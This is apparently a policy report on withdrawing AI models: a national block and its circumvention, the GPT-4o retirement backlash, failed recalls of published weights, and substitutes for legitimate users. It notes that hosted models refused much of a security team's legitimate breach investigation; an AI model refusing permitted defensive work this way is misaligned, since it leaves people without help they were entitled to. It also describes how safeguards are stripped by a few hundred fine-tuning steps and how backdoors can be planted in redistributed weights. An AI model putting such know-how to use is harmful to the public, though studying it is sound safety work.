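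Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied how the block affected work and how people tried to get around it. They compared the activity of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France before and after the block began. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half over the first two working days, a drop of 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%, then recovered. Broader measures of these users' output showed no significant change, and users who listed no organisation were unaffected.

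Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with other EU countries to study circumvention. On the first working day of the block, Italian interest in VPNs rose by 52.2 percentage points on Google's index of searches, which is scaled and does not measure the share of all searches. The average increase over the working week was 20.6 points. The number of Italians using bridges, the unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, rose by about 9.4%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. These increases show that many people looked for a way around the block, but not how many got back into ChatGPT.

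A year later, the same researchers replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which followed more than 36,000 GitHub users and added Spain to the comparison. They found no significant change in Italian users' overall output. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, while experienced users resolved fewer reported problems. The 50% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the block's effect on Italian programmers' work.

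Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down, because its answers about code were often wrong and beginners struggled to notice. Programmers could also use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard. In both Italy and the Fable 5 case, users lost one product among several, which helps to explain why the studies found so little effect on their work. Someone who wants to misuse a model could turn to the same alternatives, which would limit what a withdrawal achieves. We can learn little from either study about withdrawing all comparable models at once, which could be far more disruptive now that AI does much more of programmers' work than it did in 2023.

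### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI met more resistance when it tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, even though a newer model, GPT-5, replaced it as the default in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

Some of the protesters felt attached to GPT-4o, while others needed it for work. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of attachment, such as treating the model as a companion, in 27% of them. Other users had spent a lot of effort building their working methods around GPT-4o, and one called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected reactions in Japanese and English, and found that people writing in both languages asked to be able to choose the earlier model.

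Many of the complaints were about how OpenAI had handled the change. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. One theme was the transition, including the notice period, the pace of retirement and whether the replacement was ready. Almost 10% of the posts concerned users' rights and wider questions of AI governance, such as how much power a provider should have to change a model people rely on. The posts come from people who took part in a protest, so we can't use them to estimate how many ChatGPT users objected.

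*Empathy Is Not What Changed* interprets the reaction as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. This fits some of the posts but not the complaints from businesses, which had practical reasons to object. The paper also cites a researcher's warning that designing a model to be emotionally responsive could lead users to oppose its retirement. That would be a serious problem if a provider needed to withdraw the model for safety reasons.

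In early 2026 OpenAI announced that it would end access to GPT-4o through its API (the interface that lets other companies' software use a model) in February. The final removal came about six months after the first attempt. OpenAI could have switched the model off permanently in August, but it gave way to its customers. Anthropic had much less choice about Fable 5 because it faced a legal order, and users had had only three days to get used to that model.

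### What a provider needs beforehand

A provider can shut a model down in an evening, but preparing fully for a good shutdown takes longer. Before it needs to withdraw a model, the provider should have the following in place and agree the same steps with any cloud company that offers the model.

- A way to verify users. An internet address gives a rough location, but it does not reveal nationality, and a VPN can disguise it. Paying customers are easier to identify than people who use the model through another company's app, so contracts should say who checks those users and what information the companies may share. Days after the June order, Anthropic changed its privacy terms so that it could ask users for proof of identity, according to a sponsored post on the website of ISACA, a professional association. Providers will have to weigh such checks against users' privacy.
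- A fallback model. Opus 4.8 was already running when Anthropic switched off Fable 5, so most of the developers in Hua's study could carry on working. The provider should test the fallback on its customers' most important tasks, and make sure that it doesn't have the same dangerous fault. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest ordinary software or human staff as fallbacks where an interruption could cause serious harm.
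- A list of critical users and a plan for giving them notice. The list should show which organisations would keep access in an emergency, and whether that includes their foreign employees, whom the letter of 26 June had to exempt specifically. Other customers whose services affect safety need a direct warning and help with switching to the fallback. Contracts should state that the provider may restrict the model at short notice. For an ordinary retirement, the provider can announce the date well in advance and give customers time to test the replacement.
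- A condition for restoring access. During the June talks, officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current technology. A workable condition would name a test, a pass mark and someone independent to run it. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If governments and providers agreed on such a scale in advance, they could use it to decide both when to suspend a model and when to bring it back.

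## Recalling weights that have been published

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from everyone within hours because it held every copy. A developer that has published its weights can stop distributing them, but to recall the model it would also have to remove the copies other people have saved. Developers have made several well-known recall attempts since 2023, and copies survived each one.

### Four attempted recalls

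In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted its non-commercial terms. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that offered the files or tools for downloading them, but the requests could not stop people from sharing the files directly with one another. Within weeks, programmers were running compressed versions on laptops and university researchers had trained derivatives. Meta kept giving the weights to approved researchers, and in July 2023 it published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

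In April 2024, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia published a language model called WizardLM-2, then deleted it a few hours later because the team had "accidentally missed" a safety test. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication and tests for harmful abilities such as writing violent or disturbing content, according to a report that Slashdot reprinted. Before the deletion, several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 and uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face, 404 Media reported.

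The hosting company OctoAI had also put WizardLM-2 online just before Microsoft withdrew it, and was still inviting people to try it afterwards. OctoAI listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so anyone searching for the original name could have missed it. The name was accurate, because Microsoft's team had made WizardLM-2 by further training Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, which stayed available throughout.

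Runway removed its image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 after the model had been public for almost two years. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5 billion captioned images that developers had used to train such models, contained images of child sexual abuse. David Thiel, a researcher at the observatory, told Fortune (2023) that "legitimate platforms" could stop offering versions for download, particularly those that had no safeguards and that people often used to make abusive images.

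Runway deleted the model from Hugging Face eight months later, at the end of August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was actively maintaining. Runway never gave abuse as the reason. Copies remained on Hugging Face under other accounts, as did derivatives that people had made over the previous two years. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) also names Civitai, a website for sharing image generators, as a host of the model.

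The last case is VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model. Microsoft (2025) published it on 25 August 2025 and announced on 5 September that it had removed the speech code because people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not describe the misuse, but imitating real people is an obvious risk with such a model. Microsoft also took down the weights of the largest version, which has 7 billion parameters. According to *vibevoice-models*, a mirror on Hugging Face, its copy of that version came from someone who uploaded it one day before the removal.

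Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* later adapted the same weights to a widely used software library. Microsoft's withdrawal was also only partial, because its *VibeVoice* page on Hugging Face still offered a smaller version with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Model | Time before removal | Reason given | What the developer closed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Leaked about a week after its announcement | Recipients had no right to share it | Some websites | BitTorrent copies and derivatives |
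| WizardLM-2 | A few hours | Missed safety test | Its own pages | Re-uploaded copies, a hosted version and the original Mixtral model |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Almost two years | End of maintenance | Its Hugging Face page | Copies under other accounts and many derivatives |
| VibeVoice | 11 days | Use outside its stated purpose | The speech code and the largest model | Mirrors, a converted version and Microsoft's smaller model |

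People saved copies of WizardLM-2 within the few hours it was online, so a developer cannot count on deleting a model that attracts attention before people copy it. But all four cases are famous. If a developer deletes an obscure model that nobody has copied, the model may disappear without anyone reporting it, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often recalls fail.

### Why the copies persist

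*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI products. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

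One reason is that a copy of the weights contains the same numbers as the original and can do the same things, however many times people have copied it. A single surviving copy is therefore enough to supply everyone again. In a recall of faulty cars, by contrast, each car returned leaves one fewer on the road.

The developer also has no list of who holds the copies. A website's logs may record where a request came from, but not whether the person who made it passed the file on. Meta knew which researchers it had approved, but it could not tell from this who had the LLaMA files after the leak.

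Published weights are numbers in a file, with no connection back to the developer. The developer therefore cannot send a correction to a downloaded copy, see how people use it or block its use after withdrawing permission. The *vibevoice-models* page lists an audible disclaimer, a hidden watermark in the sound and a log of users' requests as protections built into the weights. But logging requires separate software to record each request, and people who run their own copy choose that software.

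Finally, the licence may allow people to keep sharing the model. Microsoft had released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the files and has no clause for ending that permission. The mirror kept the same licence, so Microsoft had no obvious legal basis for demanding that the mirror be removed. Meta had a stronger case with LLaMA because its terms did not allow recipients to share the weights, but it could send requests only to people and companies it could find. Governments may have little more legal power to stop the sharing, since US export law largely excludes published software.

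### What removal still achieves

According to Fortune, the proposal was to make the old version, Stable Diffusion 1.5, disappear from all but the darkest corners of the internet. Thiel did not expect it to vanish completely. Deleting a model from its main page can help make it rarer.

Fewer new people will find a model once its publisher removes the weights. Someone who follows a link from an old tutorial reaches an empty page, and a program that fetches the weights from that page stops working until its owner changes the address. An experienced user can fix the problem in minutes, but a casual one may give up. After Runway removed Stable Diffusion v1.5, the Hugging Face user muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned anyone still using the model to switch to something else, in *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*.

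The people who keep the model also lose its developer's support. When other software changes, someone has to adapt the model to it, as Bezzam did for VibeVoice. If researchers discover a fault, the developer will not fix it. The model gradually becomes less convenient to use, although someone will usually maintain a popular one.

Cautious companies have a further reason to stop using the model. Casper and colleagues point out that when many people alter and redistribute models, any one of them could insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. A company that downloads a copy from a stranger has little way of knowing whether someone has changed the weights unless it has the original file's hash to check against.

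A developer can make a removal more effective by contacting the companies that host the model and the websites that store copies on the same day. It should also say plainly what is wrong, because a company cannot easily decide whether to delete its copy if it doesn't know what danger the copy presents. OctoAI knew that Microsoft had missed a test, and it published its own toxicity results. People with copies of VibeVoice had much less information, because Microsoft named neither the misuse nor the version responsible.

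Finding derivatives of a withdrawn model is harder. Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face already struggle to identify models that break their rules, partly because there are so many models to test. Researchers have developed ways to reconstruct a model's family tree from the weights alone. A platform could use these to find the withdrawn model's relatives even when their names and hashes have changed, but it would still have to determine which ones kept the dangerous ability.

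### Deciding who receives the weights

A developer that wants more control has to arrange it before publication. One way is staged access, in which the developer first offers the model to selected people or as a hosted service and publishes the weights later. Until then, it can withdraw the model as cleanly as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, watch for unexpected uses, and improve the safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggest letting customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers during this period, so that the developer sees how people would alter it.

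Chinese developers staged their releases over short periods in 2026. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November.

Two weeks is long enough to discover some problems. Microsoft noticed the misuse of VibeVoice within 11 days, and if it had first offered the model only as a hosted service, it could have stopped before releasing the weights. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for 14 months before Stanford published its findings. Özcan and colleagues therefore want developers to base each decision to widen access on a risk assessment and evidence of safety. That is better than a fixed waiting period, provided the developer is willing to stop when the evidence is unfavorable.

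Staged access can also fail if the weights leak, as happened after Meta gave LLaMA's weights to approved researchers. Hosting the model during the first stage avoids this risk because testers never receive the weights.

A developer can also publish the weights under a licence it can end. Meta's Llama licences let the company terminate the agreement with a user who breaks the terms, who must then delete the model. This can work against companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it does much less against people who ignore the terms. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited this.

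To enforce a licence, the developer also has to show that a product contains its model. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently, and watermarks that developers can place in the weights, but they report that it is difficult to make a watermark both hard to notice and hard to remove. The developer may also lose customers, because businesses may prefer a competitor's model under the MIT licence to one they could lose the right to use.

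### Locked and expiring weights

Encryption and special hardware could in theory give a developer an off switch. Casper and colleagues discuss three versions:

- Split deployment. The user runs part of the model and the developer keeps the rest on its server. If the developer stops its part, the user's part is not enough. Sending data back and forth slows the model down, however, and attackers can easily reconstruct a missing portion when it is small. Researchers do not yet know how much harder this becomes with larger models.
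- Hardware locking. The developer ties the model to approved chips that verify it before running it. Users would need specialised, secure machines, which many smaller organisations could not afford.
- Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with data while it stays encrypted. The developer publishes an encrypted model and keeps the only means of encrypting the questions people put to it. Users must therefore contact the developer every time, and the developer can refuse.

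The last of these gives the developer the most control, but it is far from practical. Existing tools can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, at least 28,000 times as many. Casper and colleagues conclude that hardware locking and homomorphic encryption could be useful only in niche applications. They also note that none of the three is an open-weight release in the usual sense, since users can't run the whole model independently. A developer that chose one would give up much of what attracts people to open weights.

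Weights that expire would depend on the same technology. Weights are a file of numbers and can't check the date themselves, so the program or chip that runs them would have to do it. Users can replace an ordinary program with one that skips the check. An expiry date would therefore require approved hardware that needed a new key from the developer every few months, and it would have the same drawbacks as hardware locking. Casper and colleagues do not treat expiry as a separate kind of safeguard in their survey, which suggests that it is not well developed.

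People abandon old models when better ones appear, but their old copies still work. A model that could help someone build a weapon in 2026 will be able to give the same help in 2030.

### Training that resists alteration

Developers can also try to build the protection into the weights themselves. Most start by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can remove this safeguard and switch off any separate filters that came with the model. Özcan and colleagues add that users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it for an ordinary purpose, and standard tests often miss the change.

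Some open-weight models already have weak safeguards when they are released. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block requests for help with exploits or attacks when the British and American government institutes tested it.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's safeguards survive further training. One method, called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material while preserving its processing of harmless material. Other methods repeatedly alter the model during training, as an attacker might, and train it to remain safe despite the changes.

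Researchers measure how much retraining a defence can withstand in training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps or more. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best fail after several hundred when other researchers test them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

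Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack using thousands of training steps could take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so even that many steps may not be much of an obstacle. The attacker also needs suitable training material, but nobody knows how hard that is to obtain. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against deliberate harmful training before release. Governments and customers therefore have little evidence for judging a developer's claim that its safeguards will last.

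### Leaving dangerous material out

A model cannot recall what it never learned. This is the idea behind filtering, in which developers remove dangerous material from the training data. The best evidence for it comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. (The lead author is Kyle O'Brien of the research group EleutherAI, not the O'Brien who wrote *Deployment corrections*.)

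The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some of these models, they filtered the text so that the models would lack knowledge related to biological weapons. A simple program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". One version of the filter removed every document with at least two of the terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. In another, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

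The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology but showed no loss in unrelated subjects. They also resisted later training on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training did.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped, but no defence the team tried withstood further training combined with supplied information. The models tested were also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and even the unfiltered model answered only about half of the multiple-choice biology questions correctly, when guessing would get a quarter right.

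Other results are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works better for removing a whole scientific field than a narrow topic or a general tendency such as rudeness. They leave open whether it can remove an ability closely tied to useful ones, as hacking is to cyber defence. Moonshot tried something close to this a few months later.

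### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro starts from the same base as Kimi K3, with much more training on top, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. As Moonshot added this training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general data for the middle stage of training and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

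For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed security material from both stages but kept the general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts to measure their effect. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for both versions and two other open-weight models.

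| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points and doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version without the cuts had gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3, so leaving out the security material removed only about a sixth of that gain. The released model still solves well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor. An attacker who can try more than three times might also get the model to solve some of the tasks it failed.

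This comparison is valuable because developers rarely publish results both with and without a safety measure. It isolates the effect better than comparing K3.1 Pro with K3, which differ in much more than security data. Moonshot designed the test and ran it on its own model, so the scores are not comparable with results from other tests. For example, NIST gave Kimi K3 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets through the stages of building an exploit, and that score is close to Moonshot's 33.3% only by coincidence.

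The effect was probably so much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance* because Moonshot made its cuts after the base model had already learned from an enormous amount of text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시*, a Korean summary of the release, notes that Moonshot did not repeat this first stage of training, so whatever K3's base had learned about security was still there.

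The other reason is that exploiting a flaw takes skills that any good programming model needs: reading unfamiliar code, working out what the program will do, writing code and trying again when something fails. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot kept the training that produced this result, and much of it probably also helps with hacking. Knowledge about growing a dangerous virus is easier to separate, because a model can be a capable assistant without it.

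Moonshot's aim was more limited than making K3.1 Pro harmless. It says the model remains behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months, and that open weights help defenders inspect old software that nobody else examines. On Moonshot's test, the cuts also kept the model below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Without them, it would have scored higher than any other open-weight model Moonshot reported. The cuts may therefore have delayed an advance in what anyone can download, but they took little away from attackers, who could use DeepSeek's model instead.

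Omission also affects only the new model. Anyone who downloaded Kimi K3 in July still has it, and people who obtain K3.1 Pro's weights can train it on security material themselves. To get a much lower hacking score, a developer would probably have to filter the data from the first stage of training, which would be very expensive and might make the model worse at programming. If a government considers a model that scores 81% too dangerous for public release, it is safer to keep the model hosted and not publish its weights.

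## Finding a substitute for legitimate users

Moonshot's cuts removed little of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability because hackers and ordinary programmers need many of the same skills. A similar problem arises in most withdrawals, since people who use a product for good purposes will resist losing it. They are more likely to cooperate if they have a substitute that gives them the same benefit with less of the harm. Anyone assessing a substitute should check that it does the job, that it avoids the harm, and that users can manage the switch.

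The withdrawal of CFCs is the best-known case in which substitutes met all three conditions. The United States also had safer replacements for Huawei and ZTE network equipment, but took years to fund them.

### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

CFCs are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Engineers working for General Motors developed them as refrigerants in the late 1920s, when many refrigerators still contained gases that could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers later used them to propel the contents of spray cans, to make plastic foam and to clean electronic circuits.

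In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal *Nature* that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which shields life from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly break down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules in a repeating cycle of reactions.

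Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers switched to cheap gases such as butane or sold pump sprays instead. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration because butane burns and most existing equipment could not use it safely. World production of CFCs fell for a few years and then began to rise again.

In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by a fifth from 1993 and by half from 1998. As substitutes improved, governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996, with exceptions for a few essential uses.

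Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs. China and India had been reluctant to join a treaty that would make refrigerators more expensive just as their citizens were starting to buy them. The 1990 meeting therefore created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching. It has approved projects worth more than $4 billion, many of them to convert factories.

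Some users switched to other products or processes, such as washing circuits with water. Others adopted new chemicals. HCFCs damage ozone much less than CFCs do, and governments allowed them as a temporary replacement. HFCs contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners, warms the climate more than 1,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. CFC-12 causes several times more warming than HFC-134a, so the switch was an improvement, but the use of HFCs grew quickly. Under the Kigali Amendment, which governments added to the Protocol in 2016, most countries will cut HFCs by at least 80% by the late 2040s.

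The United Nations reported in 2023 that countries had eliminated nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the Protocol controls, despite some illegal production of CFC-11 in the 2010s. It expects the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol restricted the production and trade of ozone-depleting chemicals but did not require households to hand in their refrigerators. Governments could leave old machines in use because they leak, need refilling and eventually break. Old copies of an AI model keep working, so withdrawing the model depends more on users having something better to switch to.

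### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, with about a quarter of the market. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were harming health by damaging the ozone layer, but it opposed regulation for over a decade. It began to support international limits in 1986, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

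One explanation is that DuPont expected to profit. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in a 1997 article, *There's Money in the Air*, that the company used regulation to create a market for its substitutes. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and many companies could make them. The substitutes were harder to make and would sell for more, but few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal. DuPont also preferred an international agreement to an American law that left its foreign competitors free to keep making CFCs. Some European officials suspected during the negotiations that American companies already had substitutes ready.

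DuPont's research history casts doubt on that suspicion. The company identified possible replacements in the 1970s but largely stopped working on them around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. It restarted the work in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives regulation much of the credit for the burst of innovation that followed. Large-scale production of HFC-134a began only around 1990, after governments signed the Protocol.

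Scientific evidence also affected at least the timing. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop production. In mid-March, a panel of scientists convened by NASA reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. DuPont reversed its decision nine days later. Its commercial prospects can hardly have changed enough in three weeks to explain the reversal, but the panel's findings had made its 1975 promise difficult to evade.

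Chemists knew of suitable compounds before 1987, but customers could not buy them in quantity until later, so the disagreement over whether substitutes came before or after regulation is partly about what counts as a substitute. A government can set a deadline before a finished product exists if it has good reason to believe that someone can make one.

Chemists had such a reason because only a limited number of compounds evaporate at the right temperature without being too toxic or flammable. AI researchers have nothing similar for hacking. Nobody has shown how to build a model that programs as well as the best ones but cannot find and exploit flaws, and the K3.1 Pro results suggest it would be difficult. A deadline might encourage developers to try, but setting one would be a much bigger gamble than the one governments took in Montreal.

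### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

In October 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American security. *US panel* (Pennington, 2012) reports that the committee advised American companies to buy from other suppliers and said that government computer systems should contain no Huawei or ZTE parts. Other manufacturers sold equipment that did the same job. But carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying from Huawei and ZTE because the equipment was affordable and worked, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

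A carrier that chose a safer but more expensive supplier would have paid the whole extra cost, while most of the benefit to national security would have gone to other people. A warning did not change that incentive. DuPont's customers had been in a similar position until the Montreal Protocol made CFCs scarce for everyone.

A 2020 law created a programme, usually called "rip and replace", to pay carriers for removing the equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion. Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, so the FCC could at first cover roughly 39.5% of those costs, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*. In December 2024 Congress let the agency borrow the remaining $3.08 billion, which it has since repaid from an auction of radio frequencies.

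The small carriers (no more than two million customers) received full funding in the spring of 2025 and had until 8 May 2026 to finish. By 15 June, they had certified 53 of their 126 projects (42%) as complete, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Most of the others received extensions. Carriers blamed delays on the original shortage of money, late deliveries, a lack of workers and bad weather. Level 3 Communications, which is outside this group, has until May 2027, and its funding covers only about 30% of its approved costs.

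Money made a large difference. Only 13 projects were complete in the FCC's previous report, in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The number then quadrupled in about six months, after years of slow progress on partial funding. The approaching deadline probably helped too, and some carriers may have delayed their paperwork until the end.

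The FCC also has to check that carriers destroy the equipment they remove. It proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications for refusing to let inspectors in. A broadband provider in Utah agreed to pay $11,000 after admitting that it could not confirm that its old equipment had been properly destroyed, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. These sums are small in a programme of almost $5 billion, but the cases show that even physical equipment can go missing during a withdrawal.

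### The warning about Chinese AI models

In November 2026, the two House committees that investigated Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash used this history as a warning. Their chairmen argue that Chinese open-weight models are spreading as Huawei equipment did, because they are cheap and good enough. They also cite DJI, a Chinese company whose inexpensive drones were already common among American police departments, farmers and power companies when the government restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025. The chairmen write that in each case the response came too late, despite an early warning.

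They expect AI models to be harder to remove, because companies may not know which models their products contain and replacing one can take months.

The first part of this argument is convincing, but the second is weaker. DoorDash estimated that replacing even its most difficult model would take no more than six months, while rip and replace remains unfinished more than 13 years after the original warning. Replacing a model doesn't require anyone to climb a tower or wait for a shipment. DoorDash had an incentive to play down its dependence, and a less technical company might take longer. Even so, models are probably harder to find than network equipment and easier to replace once found.

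The chairmen also worry that China could change the terms of supply. They say that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Companies could keep running the versions they had already downloaded, but those would gradually become outdated. A substitute would therefore be useful to American companies even if their own government never imposed a ban.

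### A company that needs customer service

Airbnb's assistant shows how the substitute test works for an ordinary business. Suppose the US government gave companies six months to stop using Alibaba's Qwen models. Airbnb wants its guests' questions answered, and it doesn't need Qwen in particular to do that. It could train another model on its records of past conversations, check its answers to a sample of old questions, and then move a small share of live conversations to it before switching completely.

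The running cost is easy to estimate. If the model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 300 in each of the assistant's 80,000 daily exchanges, it reads 240 million tokens a day and writes 24 million. Meta released an American open-weight model called Muse Spark Open in October 2026, and hosting companies charged $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written, according to Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. At those prices, the daily bill would be:

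240 × $1.25 + 24 × $4.25 = $402

That is about $147,000 a year. The token counts are assumptions, and the estimate leaves out the engineers' time, which might cost more than running the model. But Airbnb could pay several times as much without having to close the service. A small company with many users and little revenue might find the same increase much harder to afford.

Price lists can also mislead a company comparing substitutes. Marshall imagines two models repairing the same bug. The first uses 30,000 tokens at $1 per million, costing 3 cents. The second costs twice as much per token but uses only a third as many, so its repair costs 2 cents. A company should therefore test substitutes on its own tasks and compare the cost per finished task.

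### A person who wants to hack

Suppose the government withdrew DeepSeek V4.1-Flash because it was too good at exploiting software flaws. On Moonshot's test, this model solved 85.7% of the tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81.0%. If the same rates held, an attacker who switched to Kimi K3.1 Pro would succeed 810 times in 1,000 attempts instead of 857, and could make up the difference with about 58 more attempts.

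If Airbnb had been using DeepSeek's model, it could switch too, but it would have to pay for the testing and retraining. The withdrawal would then cost a legitimate user more than it cost the attacker. To take the ability away from attackers, the government would have to withdraw every model about as good at hacking as DeepSeek's, and legitimate users would need a substitute that lacked the ability.

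Airbnb could use such a model, because answering a guest's question about a refund takes no knowledge of software flaws, but a security team often could not. When Hugging Face's investigators studied the July break-in, they needed the same knowledge as an attacker, and the hosted models they tried first refused much of the work. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that the safeguards did not distinguish between studying an attack and launching one.

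| User | What the user needs | Another model with the same hacking ability | A model without hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service department | Accurate answers to customers | Works | Works |
| Security team | Analysis of real attacks | Works | Often fails |
| Criminal hacker | Working attacks | Works | Fails |

Security teams and criminals need the same ability, so a provider cannot serve one and exclude the other through its choice of model. It has to check who its users are, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos Preview to selected defenders. It also has to relax its safeguards for the users it approves. Otherwise the safeguards will hinder their work, as they did Hugging Face's, and these users may keep a copy of an open-weight model in case they need it.

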